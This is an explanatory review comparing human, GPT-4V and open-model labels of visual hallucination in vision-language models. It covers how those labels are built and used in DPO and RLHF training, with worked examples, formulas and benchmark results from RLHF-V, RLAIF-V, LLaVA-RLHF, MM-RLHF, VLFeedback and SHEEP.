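# How accurate open-model labels of visual hallucination are, compared with GPT-4V and human labels

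## How hallucination labels are made and used in training

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes a text response. A visual hallucination is a statement in that response that the image contradicts or does not support. Such statements are common. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check models' responses to 146 prompts. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model, performed best, but 45.9% of its responses contained obvious hallucinations.

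One way to reduce hallucination is to train a model further on labels. A labeler compares responses to the same image and marks the more faithful one, and training then makes the model more likely to write responses like it. The labeler may be a person, a proprietary model such as GPT-4V that outsiders can use only through its owner's service, or an open model whose weights anyone can download and run. The practical question is whether a more accurate or more expensive labeler makes the model being trained hallucinate less.

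### One description, three kinds of label

A model might describe a photograph of two dogs asleep on a rug, with a red ball under a nearby table and a bare window behind, as "Three dogs are asleep on a rug. A red ball lies on the table, and a cat sits by the window." The count is wrong, the ball's position is wrong, and there is no cat. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts such errors into category (the cat), attribute (which includes counts) and relation (which includes positions). Most of this research does not count omissions as hallucinations, partly because human judges mind a wrong statement more than a missing one. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by describing less.

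**Ranking labels.** Suppose the same model, asked again, writes: "Two dogs are asleep on a rug. A red ball lies on the table." This response has one error and the first had three, so the labeler ranks it higher. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, collected 10,000 human preferences of this kind for their model LLaVA-RLHF. Crowdworkers chose the response with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if the two tied. A ranking label does not show which words led to the preference, and here the preferred response still wrongly puts the ball on the table. Long responses are harder to rank because each may be right where the other is wrong.

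**Correction labels.** The labeler rewrites only the wrong parts of a response, producing, for example, "Two dogs are asleep on a rug. A red ball lies under the table." The rewrite becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. Yu and colleagues built RLHF-V on about 1,400 prompts with human corrections. The annotated responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Wrong objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, wrong positions 20.3% and wrong numbers 16.5%, so the three types of error in the dog example account for 78% of what the annotators fixed. The argument for this format is that a corrected response differs from the original in little besides the facts, while two independently written responses also differ in style and phrasing, which a model may learn instead. The RLHF-V training method also gives the corrected words extra weight.

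**Claim-level scoring.** Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, broke the labeler's task into smaller ones so that an open model could manage it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A language model splits the response into single factual claims and leaves out opinions. The first dog description gives six: there are three dogs, they are asleep, they are on a rug, the ball is red, the ball lies on the table, a cat sits by the window.
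2. Each claim becomes a yes/no question, such as "Does the ball lie on the table?"
3. An open vision-language model looks at the image and assigns a probability to "yes" and to "no".
4. The response's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is the likelier answer.

A perfect labeler would give the first description −3 and the second −1. When two scores differ, the higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one, and equal scores yield no pair. The result is still a ranking of whole responses, but it is easier to produce. Since the score penalizes false claims and gives no credit for true ones, it favors short responses. The RLAIF-V procedure counters this by dropping pairs whose preferred response is too short, until preferred and rejected responses differ in length by less than one word on average.

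### From label to update

All three formats produce preference pairs, each with two responses to the same image and prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Sun and colleagues used their pairs to train a separate reward model to score responses, then used those scores to train LLaVA-RLHF with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. RLAIF-V uses direct preference optimization (DPO), and RLHF-V uses a variant of it. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) designed DPO to work without a separate reward model.

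Their derivation starts from an assumption about labelers, the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that a labeler prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between two hidden rewards. Training should then raise the expected reward while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. That problem has an exact solution, in which the reward of a response $y$ to an input $x$ is

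$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best possible model under the penalty, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at its starting point. The term $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to an input, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is a loss that involves only the model's own probabilities:

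$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big] \quad\text{with}\quad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

- $x$ is the input, here the image together with the prompt.
- $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and the rejected response.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
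- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model before this training.
- $\rho(y)$ is the log ratio of those two probabilities: above zero if training has made response $y$ likelier, below zero if less likely.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference.
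- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Let $y_w$ be the corrected dog description and $y_l$ the original, with $\beta = 0.1$, the value in RLAIF-V. Before the first update the model and the reference are identical, so both log ratios are zero, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of $y_w$ has risen by 2 and that of $y_l$ has fallen by 3. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is now 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss has dropped to 0.474. The next update still pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, but the weight on each push has fallen from 0.05 to $\beta\,\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.038, and it keeps falling as the model learns the pair.

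If the label is flipped, so that the description with the third dog and the cat counts as preferred, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes −0.5, the loss 0.974 and the weight 0.062. The update now makes the hallucinated description more likely. It is also about 1.65 times as strong as the correct update would have been, because DPO puts most weight on pairs that the model orders differently from the label. Wrong labels therefore do the most damage on pairs that the model already orders correctly.

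Standard DPO treats every label as correct. If a labeler flips a share $\varepsilon$ of its labels at random, the correct and flipped labels partly cancel, and the average gradient at the start of training shrinks to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of its size without flipped labels. The gradient is 80% of that size at a 10% error rate and zero at 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. It also describes a corrected loss that subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) analyzes this loss in detail. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates an error rate for each pair instead of using a single rate, so a pair whose label is as likely to be wrong as right has no effect.

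This arithmetic suggests that moderate random error slows learning without reversing it, but labelers' mistakes are probably not random. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) treats errors that fall mainly on close calls as more realistic. Those errors should do less harm, since the two responses are nearly equal in quality. A labeler that regularly accepts wrong positions is worse, because its errors are all in the same direction and more data will not average them out.

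Where the responses come from also matters. On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained, and the original DPO recipe draws both members of a pair from the reference model. If the responses come from elsewhere, training may target errors that the model would never have made. In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues sampled several responses from the current model with the same settings but different random seeds, so that the pair shared a style, and they drew fresh responses in each of four training rounds. A correction label is at best half on-policy, because a person has written part of the preferred response. When another team trains a different model on the same corrections, neither response is on-policy.

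### Four measurements that are easy to confuse

Accuracy on single claims is the share of claims on which the labeler's verdict matches the image. Accuracy on pairs is the share of pairs in which the labeler prefers the more faithful response. A labeler can do well on either measure and poorly on the other. For example, a labeler that never detects wrong positions would correctly judge nine of the eleven claims in the two descriptions sampled from the model, missing the ball on the table both times. Its label precision would be perfect, since the two claims it marks as hallucinated (the third dog and the cat) are false, but it would miss half of the four false claims. It would still rank the pair correctly, because it misses one error in each description and catches the two others, both in the first. If it compared the second description with the corrected one, which differs only in where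 the ball lies, it would score them equally. A single false alarm about the corrected version would then make it prefer the less faithful description.

Agreement between two labelers is a third measurement. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human judges agreed in 94% of cases on whether a response from either of two models contained a hallucination. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that one of the labelers is reliable, since two labelers who overlook the same object will still agree. Human agreement, the share of a labeler's judgments that human checkers accept, also depends on how ties are counted. In RLAIF-V, a pair passes if the checkers find the response the labeler preferred at least as good as the one it rejected, so a tie counts in the labeler's favor.

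The fourth is the quality of the trained model, which researchers measure on new responses after training. It depends on label accuracy, but also on the number of pairs, the choice of prompts, the loss and the source of the responses. A good model is therefore weak evidence of good labels unless the experiment held the other factors fixed.

### The tests and the base models

Three tests examine free-form responses. Object HalBench has the model describe photographs in detail and checks the objects it names against the labels in COCO, a public collection of photographs with exhaustive object labels. It reports a response-level rate, the percentage of responses with at least one hallucination, and a mention-level rate, the percentage of object mentions that are hallucinated. It detects objects that aren't in the picture but misses errors in their number or position. MMHal-Bench, by Sun and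 colleagues, consists of 96 questions on topics such as counting and spatial relations. A text-only GPT-4 grades each response against a human-written answer and a list of objects in the image, so the score depends on the judge as well as the model. MHumanEval, from the RLHF-V paper by Yu and colleagues, combines those 96 questions with 50 samples from Object HalBench, and people mark the hallucinated segments in the responses.

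The other tests rely wholly or partly on yes/no questions:

- **AMBER.** Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, annotated 1,004 images for objects, attributes and relations. The test has a free-description part and a yes/no part, and neither needs a language model as judge. RLAIF-V's comparisons use the yes/no part and give accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall.
- **POPE.** Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, ask only whether a given object is in the image. Half the objects are absent, and the absent ones are random, generally frequent, or frequent companions of objects that are present.
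- **MME.** Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MME*, cover perception (out of 2,000 points) and cognition (out of 800) in 14 subtasks. Those on existence, count, position and color bear most directly on hallucination.

Four base models recur, all old and small by 2026 standards. LLaVA 1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses a small two-layer network to connect the CLIP image encoder to the language model Vicuna, which has 7 or 13 billion parameters. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) still builds on it. Qwen-VL-Chat combines the language model Qwen-7B with higher-resolution images and far more pretraining data, some of it private. Muffin, with 13 billion parameters, generated the responses that the RLHF-V annotators corrected. RLAIF-V trains OmniLMM, which has 12 billion parameters, on labels that OmniLMM itself produces.

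These models had very different hallucination rates to begin with. On Object HalBench, Yu and colleagues measured response-level rates of 54.5% for LLaVA 1.5 7B, 40.4% for Qwen-VL-Chat and 19.4% for OmniLMM before any RLAIF-V training, and the RLHF-V paper reports 50.5% for Muffin. A model built on OmniLMM therefore starts with an advantage that does not come from any labeler.

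## The case for human labels

Researchers who pay people to label hallucinations do so partly because a person can check a description against the photograph, for example by counting the dogs. A model that judges the same description may repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote it, especially when the error is small. Researchers also usually judge labels from GPT-4V and open models by whether people agree with them, so on this view those labels can at best approximate human ones.

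### From choosing to correcting

For LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues held back 10,000 conversations from the model's training data and sampled new final responses to them. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then ranked the responses. The instructions they received defined a hallucination as a claim that neither the image nor real-world knowledge supports.

The crowdworkers also received worked examples. In one, both responses describe a crowded street. The first wrongly mentions an Apple store and parked vehicles, the second wrongly mentions an umbrella that nobody is holding, and the example marks the second as having fewer hallucinations. Another example is about a cat on a couch. According to its written explanation, the first response misplaces the cat's paws and the second is factual, yet the label marks the first as more faithful. One mistake in the training material is weak evidence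 about the accuracy of 10,000 labels, but evidently someone can understand an image and still rank the responses backwards.

Yu and colleagues object to ranking itself. They write that annotators usually disagree about long responses with different flaws, though they give no agreement rate. A ranking also doesn't state the right answer, so if two responses both misread a clock, preferring one doesn't tell the model the correct time.

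They put the argument as a sum. The difference $Y$ between a preferred and a rejected response has three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

- $Y_p$ is the true preference, the behavior that annotators want, such as getting the count right.
- $Y_s$ is shallow bias, a pattern that happens to go with the preferred responses but has nothing to do with the annotators' judgment.
- $Y_n$ is random variation in wording.

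Suppose an annotator prefers "Two dogs are asleep on a rug" to "In this cozy scene, three dogs are napping on a carpet." The count belongs to $Y_p$, and the choice between "rug" and "carpet" belongs to $Y_n$. If the preferred responses throughout the dataset also tend to lack openings like "In this cozy scene", that regularity is $Y_s$, and a model may learn to drop the opening instead of to count. Random wording increases the number of pairs the model needs but doesn't push training in a wrong direction. Shallow bias does, because the model can earn reward without improving.

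A correction is meant to leave only $Y_p$, but it may not quite do so. Deleting a hallucinated cat also shortens the response, so a set of corrections may carry its own shallow bias toward describing less.

To give the corrected words their extra weight, Yu and colleagues replace the log-probability of a response in the DPO loss with a weighted average over its tokens (words or pieces of words):

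$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big]$$

Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ is the set of corrected tokens, and $N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$ keeps longer responses from scoring higher because of their length. With $\gamma = 5$, the value in RLHF-V, 5 corrected tokens in a response with 60 unchanged ones get 29% of the weight, although they make up 8% of the tokens.

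Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, also used ranking but supervised it far more closely. They selected about 30,000 questions on images, videos and safety from a pool of 10 million and collected responses from strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More than 50 annotators then spent two months producing over 120,000 ranked pairs. They scored each response for faithfulness, helpfulness and ethics and wrote down their reasons before ranking the responses to each question. Eight specialists in multimodal research checked the work periodically, and low-quality items went back for re-annotation. A question with long responses took an annotator six to eight minutes on average.

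When all the responses to a question were equally poor, the annotators wrote a correct one, and when all were equally good, they deliberately added an error to one of them. Part of the dataset therefore resembles correction labels more than rankings.

### What people notice and models miss

Zhang and colleagues think this effort is necessary because current models lack the fine perception needed to compare responses. Part of their evidence is a set of cases in which they gave GPT-4o the same ranking criteria as the annotators. In one case, a geometry problem doesn't contain enough information to solve it. Two models tried to answer it anyway, and GPT-4o ranked one of their wrong answers first, while the human annotator pointed out that the problem was unsolvable. In another, the answer choices conflict with the question, and the annotator rejected every response and wrote a better one. In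 a third, the question is about a detail that isn't in the image, but several models supplied it.

These cases matter for hallucination because a labeler that rewards a confident answer to an unanswerable question will train the model to invent things. However, Zhang and colleagues picked the cases to illustrate a weakness, so the cases don't show how common it is.

The fourth situation they describe is a long response with one small visual error, which they consider hard for skilled annotators to catch and harder still for models. Their own test results fit this poorly. On 170 pairs from the dataset, GPT-4o chose the response that the annotators preferred 74% of the time overall, but 95% of the time when the responses were long. The annotators' rankings were also the answer key, so people score 100% by definition, and GPT-4o's score measures only how often it agreed with these particular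 annotators. A fair comparison would need a second group of people to rank the same pairs without seeing the first group's answers.

Yu and colleagues offer a different reason for not relying on a stronger model. They fine-tuned their finished model on 1,200 image descriptions by GPT-4V to see whether it would learn to perceive detail as GPT-4V does. It then mentioned about 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its MHumanEval responses containing a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They conclude that the model had learned to write in more detail than it could perceive. This result favors correcting a model's own responses, since a correction stays close to the model's original description. It is not evidence against GPT-4V as a labeler, because the model learned from GPT-4V's writing, not its judgments.

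### What happened to the trained models

The three projects differ a good deal in how far their models' hallucination rates fell:

| Model and labels | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B, crowd rankings | MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | 67% | 68% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B, crowd rankings | MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | 55% | 57% |
| Muffin 13B, RLHF-V corrections | MHumanEval, people as judges | 74.7% | 55.5% |
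| Muffin 13B, RLHF-V corrections | MMHal-Bench, people as judges | 68.8% | 52.1% |
| Muffin 13B, RLHF-V corrections | Object HalBench | 50.5% | 12.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, MM-RLHF rankings | MMHal-Bench, GPT-4o as judge | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, MM-RLHF rankings | Object HalBench | 44.0% | 41.7% |

All the rates are response-level. The judges and test settings vary, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

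Sun and colleagues built LLaVA-RLHF's reward model from the same instruction-tuned model whose responses it would score, and in early runs it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. To fix this, they gave it facts about the image along with each response, both in training and when scoring new responses. These facts were five human-written COCO captions or, for questions from the visual question-answering dataset A-OKVQA, written rationales. The team also penalized wrong answers to questions with a known answer, as well as length, because the trained models had become wordier and long responses contained more hallucinations. The finished system therefore relied on a lot of human writing in addition to the 10,000 rankings.

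Conversation improved clearly on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates a model's responses relative to those of text-only GPT-4. The 7B model's score rose from 86.3 to 94.1 and the 13B model's from 85.2 to 95.6. On MMHal-Bench, the average rating rose from 1.76 to 2.05 for the 7B model and from 2.43 to 2.53 for the 13B model, but the hallucination rate did not fall. The large drops in that rate had come earlier, when Sun and colleagues added human-annotated questions and captions to the ordinary training data. The rate then fell from 76% to 67% for the 7B model and from 84% to 55% for the 13B model.

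On the 7B model, human rankings alone improved conversation but did not reduce hallucination as measured by MMHal-Bench. The LLaVA-Bench score reached 93.4, while the MMHal-Bench rating stayed at 1.8. The rating rose to 2.1 only in the version that also gave the reward model factual captions and added penalties.

RLHF-V's human corrections have a better record. On MHumanEval's 146 items, the share of responses containing a hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5% (from 109 responses to 81), a relative reduction of 26%. The 34.8% reduction in the paper's abstract refers to hallucinated objects only.

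Yu and colleagues also tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of human-answered questions about images, and this step alone accounted for half of that fall, bringing the rate to 65.1%, or 95 responses. The corrections did more to reduce errors of object and position. Tuning on VQAv2 reduced errors of number from 26.0% of responses to 17.1% but left object and position errors slightly more common than before. With the full method, object errors fell to 21.9%, from 34.3% with VQAv2 tuning alone, and position errors fell to 7.5%, from 17.1%. Giving corrected words extra weight made little difference overall. With standard DPO, which doesn't add that weight, the rate was 57.5%, or three more responses than with the full method.

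The trained model also lost some descriptive quality. Its LLaVA-Bench scores fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning, while its conversation score and the informativeness of its MMHal-Bench responses improved. This is roughly what one would expect if the corrections were mildly biased toward saying less, though the drop in description is too small to account for the fall on Object HalBench.

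Yu and colleagues found that training on about 200 of their corrections produced a hallucination rate comparable to training on 2,200 of the LLaVA-RLHF rankings. People produced both sets of labels, so the result favors corrections over rankings but doesn't show whether people label better than models. The datasets also differed in more than format, because the annotators had corrected Muffin's own responses, while the rankings compared responses from a different model. When Yu and colleagues applied their data and method to the original LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, which suggests that part of the advantage came from correcting the model's own mistakes.

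**MM-RLHF**, the largest of the three datasets, produced larger gains in conversation and safety than in hallucination. Zhang and colleagues used it to train three open models with a variant of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a clear winner. For LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended conversation, rose from 15.2% to 37.2%, and the rate of unsafe behavior fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. The changes in hallucination were small for all three models. LLaVA-OneVision 7B's average MMHal-Bench rating rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but its hallucination rate did not change, the same pattern as in LLaVA-RLHF.

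One likely reason is that the annotators for LLaVA-RLHF and MM-RLHF judged helpfulness as well as faithfulness, and a model can learn to be helpful without learning to be faithful. The annotators for RLHF-V only corrected errors. The base models and training methods also differ, so this explanation remains untested.

Zhang and colleagues also compared human-ranked pairs with pairs made by sampling eight responses to each question from LLaVA-OneVision 7B and ranking them with a reward model. Training on the human-ranked pairs worked far better across their benchmarks. But the human-ranked responses came from much stronger models, some of them ten times as large, and the 7B model sometimes failed to produce any correct answer in eight attempts. No labeler could have found a good response in those cases, so the comparison overstates what the human ranking contributed.

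### How often people disagree

People disagree with each other about what is a hallucination, which is an objection to treating their labels as the standard. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) measures this disagreement in the most detail. Its dataset, SHEEP, contains 18,400 responses from five recent vision-language models and 1,600 that people wrote with deliberate errors, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three trained annotators, all fluent in the language, marked the hallucinated words in each response and classified every error as an invention, a mischaracterization, a misreading of text, a miscount or something else.

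Mickus and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict:

| Responses | Is there a hallucination? | Which type? | Which type, if all three see one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model outputs | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Outputs that a model had pre-selected | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Human-written errors | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

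The version of alpha used for the yes/no question sets chance agreement at 50%, so an alpha of 0.41 means that two annotators disagreed about 30% of the time, and 0.57 means about 21%. The annotators could see the image and had written guidelines and practice items.

Agreement on the exact words is lower still. Mickus and colleagues measure overlap by dividing the number of characters that both annotators marked by the number that either marked. On the pre-selected outputs, this overlap averaged 0.42, or 0.31 if the two also had to choose the same type of error. Some of the difference arises because annotators agree on the error but highlight different amounts of text. In one French example, a model claimed that a black sheep was grazing, and all three annotators marked this as invented. One highlighted four short phrases, another two longer passages, and the third the entire response, so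 their average overlap was only about 0.59.

Several features of the task lower agreement:

- **Uncontrolled material.** Agreement was lowest on randomly chosen model outputs and highest on the human-written responses, whose writers had instructions to include one kind of error that a reader could find by looking at the image.
- **The source model.** Alpha on the yes/no question was 0.50 for responses by Gemma 3 and 0.30 for those by Qwen3-VL.
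- **The language.** On the same question, alpha was 0.50 for Chinese and 0.32 for French. English had the lowest overlap in marked words, at 0.35.
- **Fine categories.** Annotators often confused inventions with mischaracterizations. A taxi that a response calls a bus is a misdescribed taxi to one person and a bus that isn't there to another.
- **Claims that go beyond the image.** The guidelines count "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the beach could be anywhere, but accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in view. Many claims fall between these, and the verdict then depends on what the annotator happens to know.

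SHEEP is a hard test because its questions come from collections designed around false premises and odd images, such as three-legged cats. People may disagree less about ordinary photographs. Two trained people agreed about 70% of the time on whether a random model output contained a hallucination. GPT-4o's 74% is for a different task, choosing between two responses, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a model can fall well short of perfect agreement with one person and do as well as a second person would.

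Disagreement also affects Yu and colleagues' argument that corrections are clearer and easier for annotators than rankings. A correction requires the annotator to find the false words, and people agree poorly on exactly where an error is. Much of this disagreement is probably harmless in training, since it matters little whether the annotator rewrites a phrase or a whole sentence as long as the result is true. Missed errors are more serious because they stay in both the preferred and the rejected response, so training gives the model no reason to stop making them.

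## The case for GPT-4 and GPT-4V labels

Human labeling is slow, and trained annotators often disagree about the same response. Researchers who use GPT-4V as the labeler argue that it is faster and doesn't make the disagreement worse. GPT-4V can apply a single written rubric to holiday photographs, medical scans, scanned documents and attempts to provoke harmful content, while a human project would need several kinds of specialist. It also works at a scale that people have not matched. GPT-4V labeled the 399,400 pairs in the VLFeedback dataset, more than three times as many as MM-RLHF has. In a small check, people agreed with GPT-4V's choices as often as they agreed with each other.

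### Twelve models and one judge

Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Silkie*, built the first version of VLFeedback, and Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, added prompts about safety. They constructed the dataset in four steps:

1. **Instructions.** They took 82,385 instructions on about 67,000 images from ten existing collections. Just over half ask for ordinary description, reasoning or conversation. The rest include 13,770 about text in images, 8,225 about biomedical images and 2,127 that try to provoke unsafe responses.
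2. **Responses.** At least four models, drawn at random from a pool of 12, respond to each instruction. The pool includes LLaVA 1.5, LLaVA-RLHF, Qwen-VL-Chat and GPT-4V itself.
3. **Scores.** GPT-4V sees the image, the instruction and four responses in one query. It scores every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, and gives a reason for each score.
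4. **Pairs.** The three scores are averaged with equal weight. Any two responses to the same instruction then form a pair, with the higher average preferred, unless they tie.

Four responses make six pairs, so the instructions should yield at least 494,000. Ties probably account for the missing fifth.

The faithfulness rubric is loose. A 5 means the response accurately reflects the image, a 3 means it may contain subtle inaccuracies, and a 2 means it contains "some inaccuracies or minor deviations". The rubric doesn't require GPT-4V to count or locate the errors. The dog description with three errors and the one with a single error could both reasonably get a 2.

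Li and colleagues then trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the pairs with DPO and called the result Silkie. In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues later tested both models again on a wider set of hallucination benchmarks:

| Test | Qwen-VL-Chat | Silkie | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, average rating (0 to 6) | 2.89 | 3.02 | Silkie team |
| MME perception | 1439.1 | 1539.6 | Silkie team |
| MME cognition | 362.5 | 397.1 | Silkie team |
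| MM-Vet, a test of combined skills | 45.7 | 49.9 | Silkie team |
| Object HalBench, response-level rate | 40.4% | 27.1% | RLAIF-V team |
| MHumanEval, response-level rate | 61.0% | 54.1% | RLAIF-V team |
| MMHal-Bench, response-level rate | 38.5% | 32.3% | RLAIF-V team |
| AMBER, yes/no accuracy | 81.9% | 82.2% | RLAIF-V team |

The relative gains on MME are 6.9% and 9.5%. The gain on MMHal-Bench in the original tests is small, at 0.13 points on 96 questions, and the re-test is stronger evidence that Silkie reduces hallucination. On MHumanEval, which uses human judges, the number of responses with a hallucination fell from 89 to 79 out of 146.

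Silkie doesn't seem to have achieved this by saying less. Its MMHal-Bench responses averaged 27.3 words, against 22.3 for Qwen-VL-Chat. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) includes results from an earlier paper in which Silkie also mentioned slightly more of the objects in AMBER's images (55.8%, up from 53.2%), while the share of its descriptions with a hallucination fell from 31.0% to 29.0%. The drop is modest, but most of the methods that reduced hallucination further also reduced the share of objects mentioned.

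To help isolate what the labels contributed, Li and colleagues trained one version of the model to prefer the longest response and another to prefer the response GPT-4V had written. The MME perception score fell to 1333.5 with the first rule and 1210.0 with the second, so Silkie's improvement on that benchmark comes neither from length nor from a blanket preference for GPT-4V's writing. For perception alone, however, copying GPT-4V's responses worked at least as well as learning from its judgments. When they fine-tuned Qwen-VL-Chat directly on those responses, without preference labels, it scored 1582.5 on MME perception and 50.7 on MM-Vet, both higher than Silkie. But it did worse than the original model on two reasoning benchmarks, on which Silkie improved.

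### How much the scale matters

Li and colleagues also trained on fractions of the dataset. Performance hardly changed with up to a fifth of the data, but between a fifth and the whole, the MM-Vet score rose from 45.1 to 49.9 with no sign of leveling off. They take this as an argument for labels that are cheap to produce, which is fair, but the first 80,000 or so pairs did not improve on the untrained model's MM-Vet score of 45.7. RLHF-V reduced hallucination with human corrections to about 1,400 prompts.

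One plausible reason for the difference is that the responses in VLFeedback are mostly off-policy. If VLFeedback samples its 12 models uniformly, only about one pair in six contains a response from Qwen-VL-Chat.

A broad dataset may be more useful when the aim is to train a general judge. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) compared reward models trained on VLFeedback, on RLHF-V and on POVID, a dataset whose rejected responses contain deliberately inserted errors. The VLFeedback reward model was the best at distinguishing preferred from rejected responses across all three datasets, as one might expect given VLFeedback's size and variety.

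Rare kinds of label can still have little effect when they are mixed into a large dataset. Training on all of VLFeedback made no significant difference to safety, but training on its safety prompts alone raised the average score on a safety test from 5.71 to 7.19 without lowering the MME perception score.

### What averaging does to the hallucination signal

The faithfulness score gets lost in a similar way. In VLFeedback, the overall score of a response is

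$$s = \frac{s^h + s^v + s^e}{3}$$

where $s^h$ is helpfulness, $s^v$ is visual faithfulness and $s^e$ is ethical considerations. Outside the safety prompts, the ethics score barely varies: nine of the 12 models average above 4.6. A score that is the same for both responses can't change their order, and DPO uses only the order. In most pairs, therefore, the label depends on the sum of helpfulness and faithfulness.

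Suppose that a lively description of the dog photograph includes the imaginary cat and gets 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness, while a terse, accurate description gets 2 and 5. If both get 5 for ethics, the averages are 4.33 and 4.00, so the description with the cat becomes the preferred response. DPO then makes the model more likely to mention the cat, even though GPT-4V gave the description a lower faithfulness score because of it.

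The published averages show a milder version of this effect. Qwen-VL-Chat scores 0.25 higher than LLaVA-RLHF 13B on faithfulness but 0.11 lower on helpfulness, and their overall averages differ by only 0.10.

The two scores may rarely conflict directly, because their distributions are similar. But Li and colleagues suspect this is partly because helpful-looking responses get better faithfulness scores. If so, using the faithfulness score alone would not isolate faithfulness either. They say averaging may not be the best way to combine the scores and leave alternatives to later work.

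They also warn that GPT-4V may favor wordy but inaccurate responses. In one example, two responses answer a question about the main objects in a picture of a barn. The short one names a cow and a calf. The other rambles, describing two cows, calling the image black and white, speculating about other cattle behind the windows and mentioning ear tags. GPT-4V noticed the error about black and white but missed the ear tags, which the human annotators considered a hallucination. It gave the long response 3 for faithfulness and the short one 1, saying there was no calf. Every annotator preferred the short response.

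GPT-4V also mislabeled a pair of responses for a reason unrelated to length. Asked whether there is an analog clock with a white frame on the wall, one model says yes and gives its location, and another says no. All the annotators could see the clock, but GPT-4V could not, so it gave the correct response 1 for faithfulness and the wrong one 5. It gave both responses 5 for helpfulness, even though they contradict each other, whereas in the barn example it lowered the helpfulness score for inaccuracy. The dataset's scores are therefore not always consistent, although using a single labeler is supposed to make them so.

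Li and colleagues chose these cases because people and GPT-4V disagreed, so they don't indicate how often such errors occur.

GPT-4V also rates its own responses alongside those of other models. It gives its own an average of 4.60 for faithfulness, and no other model averages more than 3.58. GPT-4V was probably the best model in the pool, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may favor responses that share its characteristics and level of detail. Favoring that level of detail could do the same harm as fine-tuning on GPT-4V's descriptions did in the RLHF-V experiment.

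### A checker that reads annotations instead of the image

For HA-DPO, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, avoided GPT-4V's visual errors by using text-only GPT-4 to label hallucinations. Instead of the image, GPT-4 works from people's descriptions of many regions of it, taken from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs.

Zhao and colleagues chose 2,000 of these photographs and had the model they wanted to train describe each one in detail. GPT-4 received each description and all the region annotations for the photograph. It labeled each sentence as correct, hallucinated or impossible to judge, and rewrote the hallucinated ones. This method produces corrections without a human annotator, but it depends on existing human annotations.

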